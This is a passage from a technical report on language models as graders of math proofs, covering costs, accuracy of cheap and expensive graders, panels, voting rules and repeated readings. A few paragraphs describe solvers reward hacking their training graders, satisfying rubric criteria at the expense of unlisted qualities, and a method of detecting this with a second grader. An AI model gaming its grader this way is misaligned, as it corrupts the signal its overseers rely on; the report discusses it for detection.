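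| Replacement | Change in average score (standard deviations) | Change in the top 30% of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower, possibly chance | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% |

The newer graders weren't consistently stricter, contrary to what Zhang and Yang describe as a common assumption. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 70% in the last column, so the two Mistral versions barely agreed on which proposals were best. Some of the difference is ordinary variation, because even a single version wouldn't choose exactly the same proposals twice.

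The new Mistral grader gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each one, so reading its comments wouldn't have revealed the problem. The same version could distinguish good work from bad on a code-review task, so a team has to test a replacement grader on the kind of work it will grade.

Switching to a better grader can also make old and new scores hard to compare. The new Qwen and Gemma versions were much better than the old ones at separating sound proposals from flawed ones, yet more than a third of the proposals in each top 30% changed. Zhang and Yang found that converting old scores into new ones with a single formula could correct the average but removed less than 8% of the disagreement about individual proposals. A formula based only on the old score can't separate two proposals that have the same old score but different new ones.

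Research proposals are more subjective than mathematical solutions, so these changes are probably larger than those on a physics exam with official answers. But the problem also arises with other material. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive graders on four other sets of judgements. Moving from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion clearly improved accuracy. Neither further increases in size nor successive releases of the MiniMax models brought similarly reliable gains from one step to the next.

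The safest way to make old and new scores comparable again is to have the new grader mark the old solutions too, which is possible only if the benchmark's owners have kept them. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), graders trained on answers from newer, stronger solvers judged older, weaker answers about as well as graders trained on the older answers did. But they were less accurate on the old answers than on the new ones, so even a single grader may not treat old and new solvers equally.

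## What does grading cost, and is a cheap model good enough?

The cost of grading a benchmark is the product of five numbers:

cost = problems × attempts per problem × solvers × gradings per solution × price per grading

If 20 AI systems each attempt 60 proof problems four times, the grader reads 20 × 60 × 4 = 4,800 solutions, once each. Grayzel paid the prices below in May 2026 to grade olympiad proofs against a reference solution.

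| Grader | One grading | 4,800 gradings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.162 | $780 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning | $0.143 | $690 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default reasoning | $0.035 | $170 |
| Gemma-4-31B | $0.0036 | $17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $0.0035 | $17 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $0.0016 | $8 |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so several companies sell access to them at different prices. Reading each solution five times would raise the bill to $3,900 with Opus 4.7 and $38 with GPT-OSS-120B.

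Most of the cost of grading a proof comes from the model's reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof at the default setting and about 10,400 at the high setting. The extra 8,000 tokens cost 11 cents, or about $13 per million. At that rate, reasoning accounts for roughly 90% of the cost even at the default setting, so leaving out the reference solution to shorten the prompt would save very little.

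Prices have fallen since May. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Opus 4.7, and now charges $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. If Opus 5.5 used the same number of tokens, the $780 bill would drop to about $620, still around 80 times the bill for GPT-OSS-120B.

Human grading costs far more than any of these. Experts spent just over 1,000 hours grading about 1,360 university-level proofs for *QEDBENCH*, or roughly 45 minutes per proof. At that rate, 4,800 proofs would take one person 3,600 hours, about two years of full-time work, and would cost $180,000 at $50 an hour. The 45 minutes includes second opinions on many proofs and written reasons for each score, so a single quick reading would cost less. Even so, for a benchmark that a team runs once, choosing between an $8 grader and a $780 one affects the cost much less than choosing between a model and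 a human.

### Grades as training rewards

The price of a grading matters more when the grades are used to train a solver, because training needs new grades at every step. Qu and colleagues trained QED-Nano on batches of 64 problems with 16 attempts at each, so each batch needed 1,024 gradings. Five batches need more gradings than the whole benchmark above. At Grayzel's prices, grading 100 batches would cost about $16,600 with Opus 4.7 and $160 with GPT-OSS-120B.

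Before training began, the team also estimated how hard each problem was. The untrained model attempted about 5,000 problems 128 times each, and GPT-OSS-20B graded the attempts. Grading all 640,000 with Opus 4.7 would have cost more than $100,000. Speed matters too, since the solver can't learn from an attempt until the grader has scored it.

A grader that gives every attempt at a problem the same number of extra marks does less harm in training than in a benchmark. Qu and colleagues used a training method that rewards an attempt for scoring above the average of all attempts at the same problem. Suppose four attempts deserve 0, 1, 3 and 4 marks and the grader gives them 2, 3, 5 and 6. Each attempt is still the same distance from the average, so the solver learns what it would have learned from the correct marks.

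The team therefore subtracted each grader's average mark for a problem from its individual marks before comparing graders. On attempts at 60 training problems, with Gemini 3 Pro's marks as the reference, GPT-OSS-20B had an average error of 1.19 marks at medium reasoning and 1.17 at high. GPT-OSS-120B, which is six times larger, had an average error of 1.16 at medium reasoning. The team chose GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning. Adding a reference solution to the marking scheme slightly increased all three errors.

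The wording of the prompt mattered much more than the size of the model. On 438 human-marked solutions, GPT-OSS-20B's error ranged from 1.21 marks with a strict prompt to 1.57 with the worst of five prompts. The comparison of model sizes used solutions that no human had marked, so it shows only that the small and large models' marks were about equally close to Gemini 3 Pro's. An error of 1.2 marks is too large for grading an individual student, although random errors partly cancel over thousands of attempts.

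A grader bias that grows during training causes harm. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to detect one. Every 20 training steps, the training grader and a stronger grader from another model family both score the solver's answers to a separate set of tasks. A steady gap between their scores may only mean that one grader scores more leniently, but a widening gap suggests that the solver is learning to raise the training grader's scores without a matching improvement in its answers. Only a small share of the gradings require the stronger, more expensive grader.

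Paying for a better grader doesn't make up for an incomplete rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that a trained solver beat its untrained version when strong graders applied the rubric, but lost when equally strong graders judged overall quality without it. The solver had learned to satisfy the listed criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric didn't mention, such as precision and conciseness.

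### Cheap graders with a reference solution

Grayzel provides the best evidence that a cheap grader can be good enough for pass/fail decisions. All the graders in the table marked the same 200 olympiad proofs with reference solutions and a pass mark of 6. The leniency and harshness rates are calculated from the published agreement and F1 scores.

| Grader | Pass/fail agreement | 95% interval | Leniency rate | Harshness rate | Rank correlation |
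|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.875 | 0.830–0.920 | 14% | 9% | 0.623 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.860 | 0.815–0.905 | 11% | 21% | 0.660 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.855 | 0.805–0.900 | 17% | 7% | 0.715 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default | 0.840 | 0.790–0.890 | 20% | 5% | 0.714 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.840 | 0.790–0.890 | 18% | 11% | 0.704 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.795 | 0.740–0.850 | 25% | 9% | 0.676 |

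Two graders' intervals can overlap even when one grader is worse, because intervals from a small sample are wide. Grayzel therefore used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out the cheap grader being worse by more than a chosen margin, here 5 percentage points. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human markers 2 points more often than Opus 4.7 did, with a 90% interval from 2 points worse to 6 points better. It passes because the interval excludes a deficit of 5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passes too, with an interval from 3.5 points worse to 4.5 points better, and both models also pass against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemma-4-31B fails because it agreed with the markers 6 points less often than Opus 4.7 did.

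A 5-point margin is fairly generous. Opus 4.7 disagreed with the humans on 14.5% of the proofs, so a grader 5 points worse would make about a third more errors.

The table also overstates GPT-OSS-120B's typical agreement, because it shows the best of four runs. Agreement across those runs ranged from 0.829 to 0.875 and averaged 0.851, half a percentage point below Opus 4.7's single run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 0.881, which is higher than the table shows. Both models still pass the test when the comparison uses these averages and accounts for the 200 proofs coming from only 30 problems. Grayzel ran the expensive models only once, so how much their results vary between runs is unknown.

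The choice among cheap graders is much less clear. On the full benchmark of 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtook GPT-OSS-120B, and Gemma-4-31B stayed last. On the 435 solutions in ProofBench, the order reversed, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.903, GPT-OSS-120B at 0.883 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 0.878. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 39% of the good proofs in ProofBench, compared with 19% on the first benchmark. Running all three graders on ProofBench cost $2.74, so a team that already has human marks can cheaply test several models on its own material.

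The expensive models ranked the 200 proofs better. Their rank correlations with the human marks were 0.70 to 0.72, against 0.62 to 0.68 for the cheap models. Grayzel suggests that this advantage may be a small-sample effect, because the cheap models reached 0.70 to 0.74 on the full benchmark. But the expensive models didn't grade the full benchmark, and their correlations would probably have risen too if its proofs were easier to rank.

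None of these graders could give a mark from 2 to 5, so the study provides little evidence about partial credit. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* used the whole scale from 0 to 7 and found that o3 did better than the other models on most measures, so a stronger grader may be worth paying for when partial credit matters.

Reducing the amount of reasoning can make a cheap grader much less accurate. On a separate sample of 200 proofs, GPT-OSS-120B's agreement was 0.84 at its highest reasoning setting and 0.72 at its lowest, close to the score of about 0.69 it would have got by failing every proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, cost four times as much at high reasoning and was no more accurate. It is therefore worth testing the reasoning setting before paying for a larger model.

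### Cheap graders without a reference solution

Small models are noticeably worse when they grade blind. Naik and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open models, GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion parameters) and Qwen3.5 (35 and 122 billion), on three sets of olympiad-style proofs. They tested each model with three prompts.

Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning. The small models were also less self-consistent. The most consistent of them, Qwen3.5-122B, was 7.6 points behind the least consistent expensive model.

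On average, the small models' leniency rate (which the paper calls the "false negative" rate) was 13.3 points higher than that of the expensive models, while the harshness rates differed by only 1.1 points. Balanced accuracy averages the two kinds of error, so it shows only about half of the difference in leniency. The full 13-point difference matters more when the grades are used as a training signal or when a solver checks its own work.

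The prompt again made a big difference. A prompt for strict step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points, far more than the gap between the best and worst models. A set of specialised prompts brought some of the small models close to the expensive ones, but required 12 calls per proof.

Newer graders still accept many flawed proofs when they grade blind. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu et al., 2026) tested 11 graders on 888 AI-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral-level problems. Experts had marked each proof as valid or invalid, ignoring errors that a minor correction would fix. The table shows eight of the graders.

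| Grader | Leniency rate | Harshness rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning | 27% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29% | 22% |
| GLM-5.2 | 33% | 18% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 37% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 45% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 4% |

A high price doesn't guarantee a strict grader. Claude Opus 4.8, which costs as much per token as Opus 4.7, passed more than twice as many of the invalid proofs as the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.5 was the strictest with invalid proofs, but it also rejected about a fifth of the valid ones, nearly always because it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a real error.

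These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary proofs, because the researchers had removed proofs that were easy to judge. The figures for GPT-OSS-120B may also be a copying error, since they are identical to another model's in the published table. But GPT-OSS-120B rejected only 32% of the invalid proofs for the right reasons, so it was a weak blind grader even if those figures are wrong.

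### Why do cheap graders look better in one study?

GPT-OSS-120B was as good as the expensive models in Grayzel's test but more lenient than most of them in the blind tests. The choice of measure doesn't explain the difference, because in Grayzel's sample its balanced accuracy works out at about 89%, compared with 88% for Opus 4.7, and it was slightly less lenient than Opus 4.7.

Grayzel credits the reference solutions, which leave the grader less to work out than if it were grading blind. A result from Kong and colleagues supports this explanation. They used GPT-OSS-120B to check the other graders' reports against the experts' written analyses, and its assessments matched human ones 96.7% of the time. The model had accepted many invalid proofs when grading on its own, but it could reliably recognise an error once an expert had described it. A reference solution helps less than an expert's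 analysis, because it shows a correct proof and not the candidate's mistake.

Reasoning effort probably explains part of the difference too. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B at its highest setting. Naik and colleagues tested high reasoning for the open models only in a smaller follow-up, and it improved their accuracy and consistency. The studies also used different pass marks, 6 in the first and 7 in the second. A grader that overlooks a minor slip makes an error when the pass mark is 7 but not when it is 6.

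Neither study graded the same proofs with and without a reference solution while holding everything else fixed. For now, a cheap grader is a reasonable choice for pass/fail grading with reference solutions, but it may not do as well without them.

### Small models trained to grade

Training can make a small grader much better, at least on material similar to its training data. Ospanov and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on AI-written olympiad solutions with planted errors. Both models graded without a reasoning phase.

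| Grader | QWK, full: before | After | QWK, blind: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.36 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |

Training improved the 9-billion-parameter model's grading from useless to poor when it had a reference solution and marking scheme. Much of the gain came from marking less generously, as its scores went from 3.2 marks too high on average to 0.3. Blind grading stayed close to chance, which suggests that the models had learned to apply a marking scheme but not to find errors on their own. The training data covered the same competition problems as the test, so part of the gain may not carry over to new problems. Even after training, both models scored well below 0.70, the minimum the researchers cite for automated scoring.

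Kong and colleagues had much more success with blind grading. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model, with reinforcement learning on about 2,000 expert annotations. The next table shows the error rates on 94 new proofs as they added each part of the method.

| Grader | Leniency rate | Harshness rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48% | 24% |
| Trained to give the right verdict | 33% | 35% |
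| Trained to give the right reasons too | 28% | 34% |
| With more annotated difficult proofs | 20% | 43% |
| With 1,200 repaired, correct proofs | 23% | 19% |
| Accepting a proof only if eight readings all pass it | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning, for comparison | 20% | 37% |

The first stages mostly made the model stricter, so it also rejected more good proofs. Difficult proofs usually contain errors, so a model trained on them can learn to reject by default. The researchers corrected this by having models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then adding the repaired proofs as examples of valid work.

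On a single reading, the trained model passed slightly more invalid proofs than GPT-5.5 but rejected about half as many valid ones. It had probably learned which slips these experts would forgive. That helps it grade to their standard, but doesn't mean the small model understands the mathematics better. The rates are uncertain because the test had only 94 proofs, and although the proofs were new, some may concern problems from the training data.

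Training a grader also has an upfront cost. If each of the 2,000 annotations took 45 minutes, as in *QEDBENCH*, the experts would have spent 1,500 hours on them. That effort makes sense for a team that needs millions of gradings but not for one that wants to mark a single benchmark.

Cheaper labels could change this calculation. *ProofVerifier* (2026) reports reducing annotation effort more than twelvefold by having several models label each proof and humans audit the results. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from formal proofs. A proof counts as correct if its Lean version compiles and a second model confirms that the written steps match the formal ones. The researchers used this method to label every step of 10,264 proofs, then trained a grader with only 4 billion parameters on them. Such labels can teach a grader to find the first error in a proof, but they don't include marks, so they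 can't teach it how much partial credit the rest of the proof deserves.

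## Is one grader enough, or are several needed?

A single fixed grader is the cheapest and the easiest to reproduce. Another team needs only the model version, the prompt and the settings to repeat the grading, and one validation sample is enough to estimate how lenient and how harsh it is. A panel combines the scores of several graders, or several runs of one grader, by a fixed rule. It costs more, is only as fast as its slowest member, and depends on every member staying available.

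*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for panels. In it, three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, voted on whether answers to factual questions were correct. The table shows each grader's kappa with human verdicts on three sets of questions.

| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
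| Best single member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost seven to eight times less at the prices of the time. On questions that required several searches, the panel's errors in measuring solvers' accuracy also varied less from solver to solver, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

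But the panel barely improved on its best member, and on HotpotQA it did slightly worse. Much of GPT-4's deficit came from its prompt. When Verga and colleagues told GPT-4 not to "overthink", its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725. The task was also much simpler than grading a derivation, since the graders only had to check whether an answer contained a known fact. Verga and colleagues left mathematics and reasoning for later work.

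### How much error does averaging remove?

Suppose each of k graders makes errors with variance σ² around its average bias, and the errors of any two graders have correlation r. The error in the panel's average score then has variance

(1/k²) × [kσ² + k(k − 1)rσ²] = σ² × [r + (1 − r)/k].

If the graders' errors are independent (r = 0), averaging three graders leaves a third of a single grader's error variance. If the correlation r is 0.6, it leaves 0.6 + 0.4/3, or about 0.73, of that variance, and the typical error shrinks by only 14%. Even averaging an unlimited number of graders with that correlation would leave 0.6 of the variance.

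Averaging doesn't remove a bias that all the graders share, but it helps when their biases point in different directions. Grayzel chose a panel of three cheap models partly for this reason. Over 400 olympiad proofs, Gemma-4-31B's marks were on average 0.51 too high, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 0.79 too low and GPT-OSS-120B's 0.02 too high. The average of the three would be 0.09 too low.

By the same formula, a panel of k graders is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent graders, which is never more than 1/r.

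### Do different models make different mistakes?

Two studies measured r for recent models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) used pairs of chatbot replies in which one reply was known to be better. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each labelled by 100 people.

| Panel | Graders | Error correlation | Worth how many independent graders |
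|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

The three strong models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. Choosing strong models from different companies didn't help, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models.

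Strong and weak models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six strong ones therefore doubled the panel's effective number of independent graders, from 1.9 to 3.8. But weak models also make more errors, and the majority vote's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% of the three strong models in the table.

Ignoring the correlation between votes can also make a benchmark result look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of the comparisons by Hossain and colleagues, the difference between two systems was statistically significant only if the analysis treated every vote as independent.

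Kohli found that the nine-model panel was hardly better than its best member on one set of questions (72.0% against 71.8%) and worse on two others (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%). This comparison favors the single grader, because Kohli identified the best model from its results on the same questions. A team without human labels wouldn't know which model to pick.

Large panels add very little over small ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, put similar questions to 32 models. On one set, 44% of the variance in the models' errors remained after averaging all 32. By the formula, averaging five would have left 54%, so the other 27 removed only 10 more points. Replacing one or two of the most accurate models in a small panel with weaker but less similar ones raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but finding those replacements required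 human labels.

None of these tasks involved long solutions. People often disagree about whether one sentence follows from another, and when a sentence is ambiguous, models may all miss the majority's reading in the same way. The correlation could be higher or lower for proofs, so tests on proofs are better evidence.

### Majority vote or unanimous vote?

On the 200-proof sample, a majority vote of the three cheap models agreed with the human markers 85.5% of the time, compared with 87.5% for GPT-OSS-120B alone, and cost about five times as much. Grayzel had expected the vote to be the safest choice. The next table shows results on all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that humans also passed, and recall is the share of human-passed proofs that the rule accepted. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

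| Rule | Agreement | Precision | Recall | Leniency rate | Harshness rate | Share of a gap between solvers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 0.873 | 0.815 | 0.812 | 10% | 19% | 72% |
| Majority of three | 0.863 | 0.744 | 0.912 | 16% | 9% | 75% |
| All three must pass | 0.879 | 0.855 | 0.777 | 7% | 22% | 71% |

The majority vote again agreed with humans less often than the best single member. The unanimous rule agreed most often, but its lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash was only 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 2.1. Grayzel predicted that the unanimous rule would score higher than the alternatives on the 600 proofs not used in earlier choices, but it tied with the majority vote at 0.873, below DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone at 0.878.

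The choice of voting rule reliably changes the kind of error graders make. Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority to accept a proof cut the number of bad proofs accepted from 107 to 45 but raised the number of good proofs rejected from 30 to 76. Precision improved by a similar amount on ProofBench, but the unanimous rule rejected 41% of the good proofs there.

The 45 bad proofs are also less worrying when broken down by human mark. Humans had given 32 of them a 4 or 5, marks that these graders couldn't award. Only the other 13, about 4% of the 310 accepted proofs, had a human mark of 3 or lower.

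A majority vote is most useful to a team that doesn't know which model grades best, since the best and worst of these three models swapped places between IMO-GradingBench and ProofBench. The vote scored one point below the best model on IMO-GradingBench and one point above the best model on ProofBench (0.913 against 0.903). A team with its own validation sample could find the best model and avoid paying for the other two.

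### Asking the same grader again

A majority vote over repeated readings helps only if the grader usually judges the solution correctly. Suppose a grader notices a certain flaw in 30% of its readings. Over nine readings, it has only a 10% chance of noticing the flaw in a majority of them, but a 96% chance of noticing it at least once. Rejecting the proof after any single objection therefore catches far more flaws, but it also rejects more correct proofs. If the grader wrongly objects to a correct proof in 3% of readings, this rule will reject that proof 24% of the time over nine readings. Barkallah and colleagues point out that extra readings under this rule can only add rejections, so the number of readings determines how strict the grader is.

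Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, compared the two rules on 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench. Adding more readings made almost no difference under majority voting, but kept improving the results when any objection was enough to reject a proof. They then built a more efficient version, which checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. With at most seven checks per proof, this cut GPT-5 mini's leniency rate on the full benchmark from about 34% to 18% and raised its harshness rate from 8% to 15%.

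Some of those extra rejections may have been right. Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that humans had given full marks but GPT-5 had rejected. They judged that nine contained a critical error, nine contained a minor one, and GPT-5's objections to the other two were baseless. The reviewers started from the model's objections, which may have swayed them. With the much smaller Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless, so this rule is risky with a weak grader.

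Grayzel got a similar result from three runs of one model. For GPT-OSS-120B, agreement with humans averaged 0.851 on a single run, 0.847 with a majority vote of three runs and 0.888 when all three runs had to pass the proof. Three runs of this model cost a little over half as much as the panel of three models, whose unanimous vote averaged 0.902. The improvement probably came mostly from making a lenient grader stricter on a set where most proofs should have failed. A stricter prompt might have achieved some of this with a single call.

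Partial credit benefits less from extra gradings. When Ospanov and colleagues used the most common mark from 16 readings instead of a single reading, QWK rose by about 5% in relative terms. They had set the models to answer with very little randomness, which made the readings more alike. Using five runs instead of one reduced ProofGrader's error by only 0.05 marks, and averaging repeated one-call gradings didn't consistently help in the RefGrader study. When Yeadon's team averaged five different models on physics questions, the result was no better than the best model alone.

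Grading a solution repeatedly also can't correct a mistake that the grader makes every time. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs of two hard USAMO problems. Every proof contained critical errors, but GPT-5 passed seven of them, and neither taking the majority verdict of five readings nor providing a reference solution fixed this.

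Repeated readings were more useful for choosing the best of several proofs, because an average over many readings can separate two proofs that would both pass a single pass/fail reading. In the same study, selection improved up to 32 readings per proof and then levelled off. Averaging the scores of different models generally did no better than using the best model alone.

Taking votes over several readings can also make a grader's strictness adjustable. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports how many flawed proofs GPT-OSS-120B could catch in three sets of solutions while rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. A single reading rejected too many valid proofs in two of the sets. With 16 readings and a suitable threshold, the model met the limit on all three and caught 36% to 69% of the flawed proofs. OSVerify, a method in which one step proposes possible errors and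 another checks them, caught 58% to 85% and did better than voting with the same number of tokens. These percentages are rough because each set had only 35 to 50 valid solutions, so the 5% limit allowed one or two wrong rejections.

### Twelve calls with different prompts

If repeated readings fail because they miss the same errors, one remedy is to have the grader check for something different each time. Naik and colleagues had an AI agent search for a set of prompts and a voting rule that would make GPT-OSS-120B a better blind grader. The resulting panel makes 12 calls to one model. Five use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different specialised prompt, such as one for checking whether the proof meets the conditions of every theorem it uses.

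The panel accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 calls pass it. Acceptance therefore requires passes from at least three of the seven specialised calls and at least one of the five general calls.

The panel improved the balanced accuracy and self-consistency of the open models on all three sets of proofs in the study. On ProofBench, Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy rose from 75.5% to 85.2% and its self-consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%. It improved even though the researchers had tuned the prompts only on GPT-OSS-120B, so the gains aren't specific to that model. But on IMO-GradingBench, which supplied the proofs used for tuning, GPT-OSS-120B with the panel still passed 14% of the flawed proofs, compared with 5% for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning.

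Two comparisons suggest the variety of prompts matters. Repeating the best single prompt 12 times gave worse results than using varied prompts, even though the researchers chose the best voting threshold for it. Combining all the instructions into one long prompt worked about as well as an ordinary prompt. Naik and colleagues explain that repeated votes on a borderline proof are highly correlated, so their total stays close to the threshold and the verdict changes between runs.

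Twelve calls to a cheap model can cost less than one call to an expensive one. At the price Grayzel paid, twelve calls to GPT-OSS-120B would cost about 2 cents, compared with 3.5 cents for one call to Gemini 3.1 Pro at its default setting.

### MABGrader

MABGrader, a procedure by Ospanov and colleagues, uses its extra calls to compare possible marks. The model first writes a justification for each mark from 0 to 7, as if that mark were correct. The same model then acts as a judge. In each round it picks one mark, reads the justification and rates its fairness from 1 to 5. The program converts this rating to a number between 0 and 1.

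Choosing which mark to examine next is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler deciding which slot machine to play. After rating every mark once, the procedure picks the mark g with the highest value of

average rating of g + c × √(2 ln t / N),

where t is the round, N is how often the judge has already rated g, and c controls how much the procedure explores. The researchers used c = 0.25 and 16 rounds. Suppose that in round 13 a mark of 5 has an average rating of 0.75 from four ratings, while a mark of 3 has a single rating of 0.5. Their values are 0.75 + 0.28 = 1.03 and 0.5 + 0.57 = 1.07, so the judge looks at the 3 again. Its rating is lower, but also less certain.

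The table compares MABGrader with plain grading on the 48 Trojan-Bench solutions, with a reference solution and marking scheme.

| Grader | QWK, one reading | QWK, most common of 16 | QWK, MABGrader | Score bias, most common of 16 | Score bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.66 | −0.62 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.63 | +1.38 | +0.34 |
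| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.57 | +1.81 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.35 | +2.15 | +0.20 |

MABGrader helped the three generous graders most, and much of its benefit seems to come from making them less generous. Having to defend low marks as well as high ones may make a model give flaws more weight. But removing the bias isn't enough to make a grader reliable. Kimi K2.5's average mark became almost exactly right, but its QWK stayed at 0.35 because it still gave many solutions the wrong mark.

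The best grader gained almost nothing from MABGrader. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaging 16 plain readings and rounding gave a QWK of 0.69, higher than MABGrader's 0.66. MABGrader also needs more calls, because the model writes eight justifications before the 16 ratings. It requires a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't replace blind grading. The test covered only 48 solutions to six problems, so even the larger gains are uncertain.

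### More gradings or more solutions?

A benchmark team with a fixed budget can grade each solution several times or collect more solutions. Suppose it wants to estimate a solver's average mark from n solutions, each graded k times. Let σs² be the variance of the true marks between solutions and σg² the variance of the grader's random error. If a solution costs cs to produce and a grading costs cg, the budget is B = n(cs + k·cg). The variance of the estimated average is

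(σs² + σg²/k)/n = (σs² + σg²/k)(cs + k·cg)/B.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on k. One, k·σs²·cg, grows with more gradings, and the other, σg²·cs/k, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

k* = √(σg²·cs / (σs²·cg)).

Suppose solutions are marked out of 7, the grader's random errors have variance σg² = 1.5 (typically about 1.2 marks), and the true marks have variance σs² = 7 (a standard deviation of 2.6 marks). If producing a solution costs the same as grading it, the optimal number of gradings per solution, k*, is 0.46, which is below 1, so one grading is best. Grading every solution twice on the same budget would increase the variance of the estimated mean mark by 37%, because the team could afford only two-thirds as many solutions.

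If grading costs a hundredth as much as producing a solution, four or five gradings per solution are best (k* = 4.6). The benefit is small, though. For the same budget, two gradings reduce the variance by 8% compared with one, and five reduce it by 11%. Even unlimited free gradings could remove only 18% of the variance (1.5/8.5), because the rest comes from differences between solutions.

Only errors that change from one grading of a solution to the next count as random. On Trojan-Bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's errors had a variance of about 4 around its average bias. If the errors in two gradings of the same solution had a correlation of 0.6, only 1.6 of that variance would be random. The other 2.4 would remain however many times the model graded the solution, so it counts as variation between solutions. For a grader 100 times cheaper than the solution, k* would then be √(1.6 × 100/9.4), or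 about 4. Treating all the error as random would suggest seven or eight gradings, but the extra ones would mostly be wasted.

The extra solutions should come from new problems where possible. Attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so they add less information than the formula assumes.

### Which uses can rely on a single grader?

One grader is usually enough for a benchmark that compares clearly different solvers over many problems. The grader's random errors mostly average out, and a panel wouldn't remove the bias its members share. A panel makes more sense when the grader is related to one of two closely matched solvers. In *QEDBENCH*, Gemini scored its own family's proofs 0.033 higher than expected. Averaging its scores with those of two graders that had no such preference would reduce the advantage to 0.011.

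A single cheap grader can also assign most of the scores during training, while a second model checks a small sample for signs that the solver is learning to exploit the first grader.

A single grading pass isn't enough when a system searches through many attempts and accepts whatever the grader approves. Requiring different models or prompts to agree reduces the number of bad proofs accepted but doesn't make the search safe. In the earlier example, a grader always missed the errors in 2% of a solver's attempts, so it had an 87% chance of accepting at least one flawed attempt in 100. Adding a second grader that accepts half of those flawed attempts would lower the chance only to 63%. An important proof still needs a human expert or a formal check.

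A single model should not decide a student's mark. Collecting more solutions would not help, because the exam is already over and each mark has to be right. A panel of models can show which scripts most need a human examiner, because graders tend to disagree on the ones they get wrong. In Kohli's largest test, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 of 1,000 questions and were right on 91% of them, while the majority answer was right on only 63% of the rest. But a human who checked only the disagreements would have missed 29 questions on which all nine models gave the same wrong answer.

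## How should scores from a model grader be checked, corrected and reported?

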